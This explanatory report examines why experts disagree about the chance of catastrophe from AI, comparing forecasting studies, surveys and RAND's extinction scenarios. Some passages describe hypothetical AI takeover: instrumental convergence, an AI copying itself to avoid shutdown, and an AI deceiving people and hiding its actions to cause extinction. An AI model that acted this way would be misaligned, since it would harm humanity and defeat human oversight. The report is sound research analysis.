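The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

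| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 170 to 1 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 to 1 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 5 to 1 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups agree more about wider harms and longer periods. Including more harms lowers the ratio between the groups' estimates from 170 to 5, because sceptics find a terrible but survivable disaster much more plausible than one that humanity would not survive. It does not shrink the gap in percentage points, whereas lengthening the period narrows both the ratio and the gap.

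The concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics expect it over a longer period, with a 12% chance of a bad outcome in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. This gives the two groups some common ground, but it doesn't much help a government deciding what to do this year. The participants also warned that such distant forecasts were very uncertain.

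Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

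The two groups disagreed most about AI's goals. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Most sceptics agreed that an AI could develop a goal that led it to kill everyone, but saw no strong reason to expect that goal rather than one of the many others it might have. Concerned participants answered that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and remove threats, a tendency known as *instrumental convergence*.

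### Arguments from a podcast

The Institute's team published a journal version of its study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in Risk Analysis in 2025. Koçak and colleagues, who did not bring any opponents together, cite it as independent support for their own conclusion that disputes about AI risk are mostly about causes and forecasts.

The study used two language models to break each podcast guest's argument into premises, and a third to compare the results and make the final choice. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also filled in premises that speakers relied on but did not state. For the debate on extinction, the study paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, and kept a pair only if one person could not consistently believe both.

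About two-thirds of the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others, were about causes and forecasts. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises in these arguments but 25.7% of the root disagreements, while facts made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the root disagreements. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted into types.

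The models traced the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three roots:

| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | Yes, it will become cleverer in small steps | No, systems will keep improving and start to modify themselves | Forecast |
| Could well-behaved AI systems make a failure recoverable? | Yes, people could use them against rogue ones | No, an existential failure allows no second chance | Cause |
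| Does the history of countermeasures to new technology apply? | Yes, countermeasures have always emerged | No, people could recover from their earlier mistakes | Fact |

Two of the three root causes of the disagreement are about recoverability. Four smaller disagreements followed from the first question, including whether LeCun's comparison of AI to the jet engine is better than Yampolskiy's comparison of permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build.

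The debate about AI companions looked different. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued on the podcast that conversational AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but objected that contact with real people is better, so feeling less lonely because of a machine is not the same benefit. Values made up 33.4% of the disagreements in this debate, against 25.6% of the premises, and definitions were also somewhat over-represented. But the sample had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

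### Whether sceptics have missed the literature

A third explanation is that people who dismiss the danger don't know the research on it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will ruin humanity's future.) Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then how much they agreed with statements about risk.

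About 63% of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew less about it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated (the correlation between knowledge and agreement was −0.23). Among those who knew *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

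Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.23 means knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read a good deal about AI safety and put questions to experts in the field, and their median moved by 0.02 points.

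Field's own experiment gave a similar result. Each respondent read one of four short texts, ranging from a vivid account of AI's near future to a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. The sample was also small and probably unrepresentative. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey.

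Field found that certain opinions went together. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Jedlička similarly describes the public disagreement among experts as partly a contest between rival ideas of what AI is and what it means for society.

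### How the studies limit disputes about definition

Disputes about definition probably matter more than the podcast study's 4% suggests, partly because the word "catastrophe" is vague and partly because each study's design excluded some of these disputes before anyone could count them.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave all its participants the same definition of catastrophe. It excludes a dictatorship that rules billions of prosperous people forever, and a war that kills 99% of humanity if the survivors rebuild. Participants who thought those were the catastrophes to worry about could say so in the discussion, but not in the main forecast. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed about the probability of extinction, which helps explain why they argued about probability.

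Koçak and colleagues left out pairs of conclusions that did not contradict each other, which removed 18% of the pairs on extinction and 74% of those on AI companions. They read the second figure as an early sign that the two sides were making claims about different things. Two people who use a word differently often don't contradict each other, so the method discards many of the disputes that a definition would settle.

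Some of these disputes may also have been given a different label. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee safety permanently. The models classified these conclusions as contradictory, but one person could believe both if "manageable" allows for a small remaining risk. Part of the disagreement may be about how safe is safe enough, which is a question of values. Yampolskiy's claim that an existential failure allows no second chance is also close to true by definition. LeCun could accept it and still deny that a rogue AI would cause such a failure.

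Field defined artificial general intelligence for respondents, but the statements they rated did not specify which harms counted as "catastrophic". Some respondents seem to have had different harms in mind. One said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that slowly accumulate. Someone with this view could agree that catastrophic risks are overstated if they take the phrase to mean rogue AI, but disagree if they take it to include the decline of democracy.

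These problems do not mean that the dispute is only about wording. When the forecasters considered a much wider set of harms before 2100, the two groups were still 27 points apart.

### Selection

Survey results depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard University gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a very similar question, the median was 5%. People who go to a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The audience also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges of probability instead of writing a number, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

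Specialists also choose their field and whether to answer surveys about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than other experts. Its respondents rated only the risks in their own areas, where their concern may be highest. They could still be right, because someone who finds good evidence that AI is dangerous has a reason to become a safety researcher. But the number of worried specialists is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is.

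The organisers of the adversarial collaboration deliberately chose its participants, and found the concerned ones partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two groups' medians therefore show how far apart the groups were, but not how many experts belong to each.

### Incentives

People who earn their living from AI have a reason to think it is safe. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely than others to reach pessimistic conclusions. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, followed by academics at 3.27. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, but they were 9% of the sample, or about ten people at most.

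Safety researchers have incentives too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if the concerned group is right, its members may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster who decided that the risk was 2% would lose very little. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but superforecasters may also want to protect a reputation for caution.

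None of the three studies tested the effect of incentives directly. The figures on industry would look the same if people who already thought AI was safe were more willing to work for AI companies. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people as they moved between jobs and see whether their estimates changed afterwards. Incentives also cannot easily explain the whole pattern, since some of the most prominent warnings come from the heads of AI companies, though critics call those warnings advertising.

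### Worldview and trust

Rosenberg and colleagues think that many of the disagreements they saw were about more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the distant future usually fail. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived on most continents, and thought people might be in the same position once AI is much cleverer than they are. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

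The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary thought this might be special pleading if the group trusts such arguments only about AI. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to argue from theory, because precedent is against them. A third said this may be true, but long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and an argument's failure to persuade good forecasters is strong evidence against it. The third reader's point is a good reason to doubt any single chain of reasoning, but a weaker reason to trust the sceptics' very low estimates, because forecasters have mostly proved their skill on questions that resolve within two years.

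Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them in other debates. If they do, the disagreement comes from a general difference in how people reason, and more facts about AI may not resolve it.

The podcast study could easily miss this kind of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types of premise do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence. On the podcast, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen rejected arguments for existential risk because they offered no testable hypotheses. He was mainly objecting to a method of reasoning, but the models had to divide his objection among facts, definitions and values.

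Worldviews also affect whom people believe. The forecasters considered whether their views would change if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, halved their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said it would not change their view. The sceptics' own most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which mattered much less to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think that when people follow colleagues whose reasoning they trust, they are probably assuming that new evidence changed those colleagues' minds, rather than merely conforming.

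This makes some kinds of evidence much more useful than others. Another open letter from safety researchers would give most sceptics no new information, and another optimistic forecast from superforecasters would do little to reassure the concerned. Both groups said they would pay attention if METR or a similar group tested a model and found that it could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they disagreed about what that result would mean, and a few concerned participants said it would reassure them because someone had caught the danger in time.

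## How likely a catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Sceptics and concerned researchers can give probabilities that differ more than a hundredfold for the same definition of catastrophe. Changing the definition can also move one group's estimate from 62% to 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which brought those two sides together, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the medians as 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.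 As with the hypothetical mix of SB 53's deaths and MIT's dollars, the death toll will determine whether an event counts in almost every case.

The Institute also asked about an AI-related *global catastrophe*, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

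Other studies have used other definitions. In 2022 the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast global disasters and tried to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the headline results, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote and criticise the tournament's figures for extinction by AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Prioritizing risks from AI* summarises the 2026 Delphi study, in which 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk, assuming the world carries on as it is.

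| Study | Harm | Period | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | Experts 1% (slow progress), 5% (rapid) |
| LEAP, 2026 | The same | By 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
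| XPT, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | By 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% |
| XPT, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
| XPT, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No end date | Researchers 5% |
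| Delphi study, 2026 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, from one type of AI risk | Five years | Experts more than 10% for each of 18 risks |

Superforecasters were less worried than the experts in 2022, but in 2026 they gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts did. They seem to be sceptical about how far a disaster would spread.

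The public's lower figure is more surprising, because the public tends to be warier of AI than researchers are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers surveyed. People can distrust a technology more than experts do and still think a particular disaster is less likely than experts think it is.

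Combining the panel's 1% and 5% into a single forecast requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), seemed to supply those probabilities, but the Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario, but someone could expect that and still be almost certain that progress will be moderate.

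### Two panels that seem to contradict each other

The Delphi experts' estimates look far too high compared with LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave the 50-death event a 62% chance by 2050 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happens at all. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Yet the Delphi experts gave each of 18 separate risks more than a 10% chance over roughly the same five years, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high.

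The 16% is approximate, because the product of two medians is not always the median of the products. Suppose three experts give the event a 40%, 62% and 90% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 60%, 10% and 25% chance of happening by 2031. The medians, 62% and 25%, again multiply to about 16%. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 24%, 6% and 23%, so the median estimate that the event happens by 2031 is 23%.

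The gap comes more from the definitions than from the arithmetic. Both studies count $100 billion in damage, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify in either, however few people it killed. The Delphi experts could also count civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which LEAP's definition excludes. LEAP's own experts find such harm plausible. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of eight leading democracies, a group that includes the United States and India, will become authoritarian by 2040.

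Losses can also add up without any single event. In 2025, Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime, according to the FBI. Even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, so the total since the start of 2026 would pass $100 billion during 2029. Not all of this crime involves AI, but a Delphi respondent who was rating fraud as a type of risk, rather than as a single event, could reasonably have counted much of it.

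Some of the gap between the Delphi and LEAP estimates probably remains. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. But many of the risks overlap. One attack on the banks could count as a cyberattack, a loss of control and an economic collapse. If the risks overlapped completely, the total could be as low as 10%. LEAP's 16% is consistent with the Delphi ratings only if the risks overlap almost completely or most of the Delphi total comes from harms that LEAP's question excludes. Experts who rate risks one at a time may also never check the combined probability their ratings imply. The Institute could test these explanations by asking its own panel to use the Delphi definition.

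### What surveys of researchers measure

The AI researchers' answers varied widely around their median of 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% and that the mean was 16.2%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, answers its critics in the group's *FAQ*. About 15% of the researchers she contacted took part, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as the whole group, 5%. This is good evidence that the figure does not depend on worried researchers being more likely to respond.

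The question's wording is a bigger problem. The organisers randomly gave each researcher one of three versions. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Grace accepts that the experts' predictions are inconsistent, and that some respondents were probably thinking of terrible outcomes other than extinction.

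Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In one experiment by the tournament's organisers, respondents read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before giving their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who gave percentages. A similar drop would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought hard about the subject also give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These points make it unlikely that the 5% is a rounding error, but they do not show which format is more accurate.

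O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask researchers for a probability at all, because doing so treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their own survey, from summer 2024, is newer and larger, with 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Grace objects that the response rate was 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, but that includes everyone who began the survey. The responses they analysed came to about 4% of the people they invited.

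The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about fraud that is happening now. The 3% is the share of researchers who rank extinction first, which is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

Language models agree with each other far more than researchers do. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, but longer reasoning barely changed them. The models' agreement adds little evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks they are probably echoing what people have written, and notes that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Averaging the models' answers with the researchers' would probably count the same opinions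 twice.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these short-range questions.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. On three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Both groups overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected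 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. It may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

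The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This weakens the argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve more weight because of their record, but it doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either.

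The mistakes about AI progress are indirectly relevant to the estimates for 2100. LEAP's experts think a global catastrophe by 2100 is about five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. By that reasoning, anyone who expected in 2022 that AI would improve slowly put the risk too low. But an AI winning a mathematics medal is no evidence about whether people can control AI, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected AI to become powerful and people to control it.

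Forecasters may be adjusting. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, although it underestimated growth in AI revenue. But in 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, and it happened within the first year. One early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but it is another case of forecasters underestimating AI progress.

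### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three ways a forecaster can justify a probability works for extinction by AI. One is to look at similar past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar cases, and we can learn very little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

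Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from the physics how often much larger ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop, so estimates of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or higher, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

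A forecaster with an excellent record might deserve trust even without an explanation, but a record shows almost nothing about skill at very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so hugely exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose the two forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better score. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still hundreds of times more than the tournament asked.

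They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Selection may affect forecasters as well as AI researchers, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. Some forecasting sites use a rule that gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side. These are plausible reasons for exaggeration, but the 2022 results suggest that forecasters can also guess too low, at least about how fast AI improves.

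Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people based on a probability that the governments cannot explain. For example, a ban on downloadable models justified by a 10% estimated risk of catastrophe would impose a cost on many businesses, which are entitled to ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it for their own decisions.

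### Averaging experts who differ a thousandfold

Combining many guesses might still produce a useful number. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, has studied when it does, using questions whose true answers later became known. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated 586 quantities. The errors were *fat-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are so common that the average error never stabilizes as forecasts are added.

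One way to combine ten experts' estimates of a quantity is to average their best guesses. Another is to ask each expert for a range of values with probabilities, combine these distributions into one, and take its middle value. Over 49 panels, the first method missed by an average of 1,472 times the true value and the second by 3.8 times, or 2.2 times when it gave more weight to experts who had done well on test questions. In a later article, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) concludes that adding more experts makes an average of best guesses worse, and that analysts should combine only probability distributions.

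Others find the problem less severe. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports tails that are mostly fatter than those of a bell curve but much thinner than Cooke's, and recommends averaging the mean and the median. In a comment on Cooke's article, Robert Bordley argues that best guesses with margins of error can still be informative in some cases.

Cooke's warning applies less directly to the chance of a catastrophe, because his experts were estimating quantities. An estimate of a quantity can be a million times too large, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far one extreme answer can move the average. Also, for a yes-or-no question, combining the experts' distributions with equal weights is the same as averaging their probabilities. Cooke's recommended method would therefore give the researchers' mean of 16.2%, not the median of 5% that most people quote.

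The choice between the median and the mean can change the estimate a great deal. If five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 12%. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean. But the 50% forecast accounts for 10 of those 12 percentage points, so that person needs a good reason to trust it as much as the others. For an event this rare, no record of past forecasts can provide that reason.

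Cooke's approach could improve the surveys. The organisers could ask each expert how many people AI will kill by 2050, with probabilities for a wide range of death tolls. One set of answers would then give a probability for every threshold, from 50 deaths to 10% of humanity, without a new survey for each definition. The organisers would have to ask specifically about the most extreme outcomes, because Cooke's panels usually give only a low, a middle and a high estimate, and for many experts extinction lies far above the high one.

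### Personal estimates in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Gulf News reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, responded on X that people there really do believe AI could kill all humans, and estimated the risk at more than 10% over the next decade. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" and said the situation was still controllable.

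Hubinger's estimate is far above LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. Hubinger gave more than twice that chance that everyone would die, in less than half the time.

Geoffrey Hinton has given two estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his personal estimate from 2024, which was more than 50%. He has usually told the public 10% to 20%, to allow for the views of colleagues who are less worried. A survey that mixed personal estimates with estimates adjusted for colleagues' views would count some people's opinions more than once.

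Abbass is right that these numbers are not measurements. No one else could repeat the steps that led Hubinger to 10%, and humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove the estimate wrong. But "still controllable" is also a forecast, and Abbass gave no method for it either. Leaving out the number makes a forecast harder to criticise but doesn't give it a better basis. At a Harvard conference in June 2026, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, said that experts often prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

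### What a government can do with them

Grace points out that a government's decision to regulate a technology, or to leave it alone, already relies on a guess about how harmful it will be. In her view, the researchers' rough estimates are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge, and are a reason for urgent further study more than for acting on the exact figures. Even if the 5% is inaccurate, the estimates also refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

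In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or harmful either. Englander would look for policies that make sense over a range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience fits this approach, since better screening of synthetic DNA is worth its cost whether the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic is 0.1% or 3%.

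Readers made a similar point in comments on an article by the commentator Richard Hanania about how widely experts' estimates differ. One argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, reducing it by several orders of magnitude. That is convincing for those two numbers, but the estimates in dispute run from about 50% to well below 0.1%. If the chance is at the bottom of that range, a burdensome restriction on AI could easily do more harm than it prevents. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most burdensome policies, because the case for them depends most on getting the probability right.

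A low forecast may already assume that governments will act. Some LEAP forecasters, for example, thought a catastrophe was unlikely to kill 10% of humanity because smaller disasters would first lead to protective rules. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If governments did nothing because of the panel's 1% forecast, they would remove one of the reasons it was so low.

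Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told the Harvard conference that forecasters should start from the questions policymakers care about. They could, for example, ask how likely a 50-death event is by 2035 if Congress requires independent testing before release, and how likely it is if Congress does not. A forecaster who exaggerates both answers by the same factor still gets their ratio right, so the comparison may be more reliable than either number.

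## Whether the world could recover

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people around 1349. How quickly England recovered depends on what you count. Its population did not return to the old level until the seventeenth century, but within a generation many surviving labourers were better off than before, because workers were scarce and landowners had to pay them more. In 1351 Parliament ordered wages back to their 1346 level, which would have helped the landowners recover at the labourers' expense.

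Anyone who claims that the world could recover from an AI catastrophe should say what condition it would recover to, by when and for whom, and who would bear the burden. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a modest standard that doesn't require survivors to rebuild today's institutions or technology. The deadline matters just as much, because the world could have a 95% chance of recovering within a thousand years but only a 5% chance of recovering within the survivors' lifetimes.

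Humanity could not recover from extinction, but the survivors of a collapse might rebuild. A lasting bad political order could leave people alive, and even rich, but unable to change who governs them. Publishing a dangerous AI model may not hurt anyone at first, but it can't be undone. OpenAI's criterion of "irremediable" harm could cover all of these, but showing that harm is irremediable takes different evidence in each case.

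### Extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove it. They worked out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the atmosphere. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count a collapse that left survivors.

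They concluded that nuclear weapons could not cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

Other researchers disagree. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet listed nuclear war followed by famine among the threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, according to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die from famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. But about 3 billion people would still be alive, so anyone arguing that such a war could cause extinction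 has to explain how the survivors would die.

RAND's finding that AI could not start such a war holds "at present" because of strict safeguards in the systems that control the weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). That could change if governments gave AI a role in the chain of decisions or an AI broke into those systems.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them with few people left to run its power stations and data centres. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but they could not rule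 it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI would get that far. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

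The clearest threat RAND's team found came from certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of these gases in the atmosphere, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, but could not see clearly what AI would contribute to it.

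The team concluded that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. To cause extinction in any of them, an AI would need to aim at it, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance.

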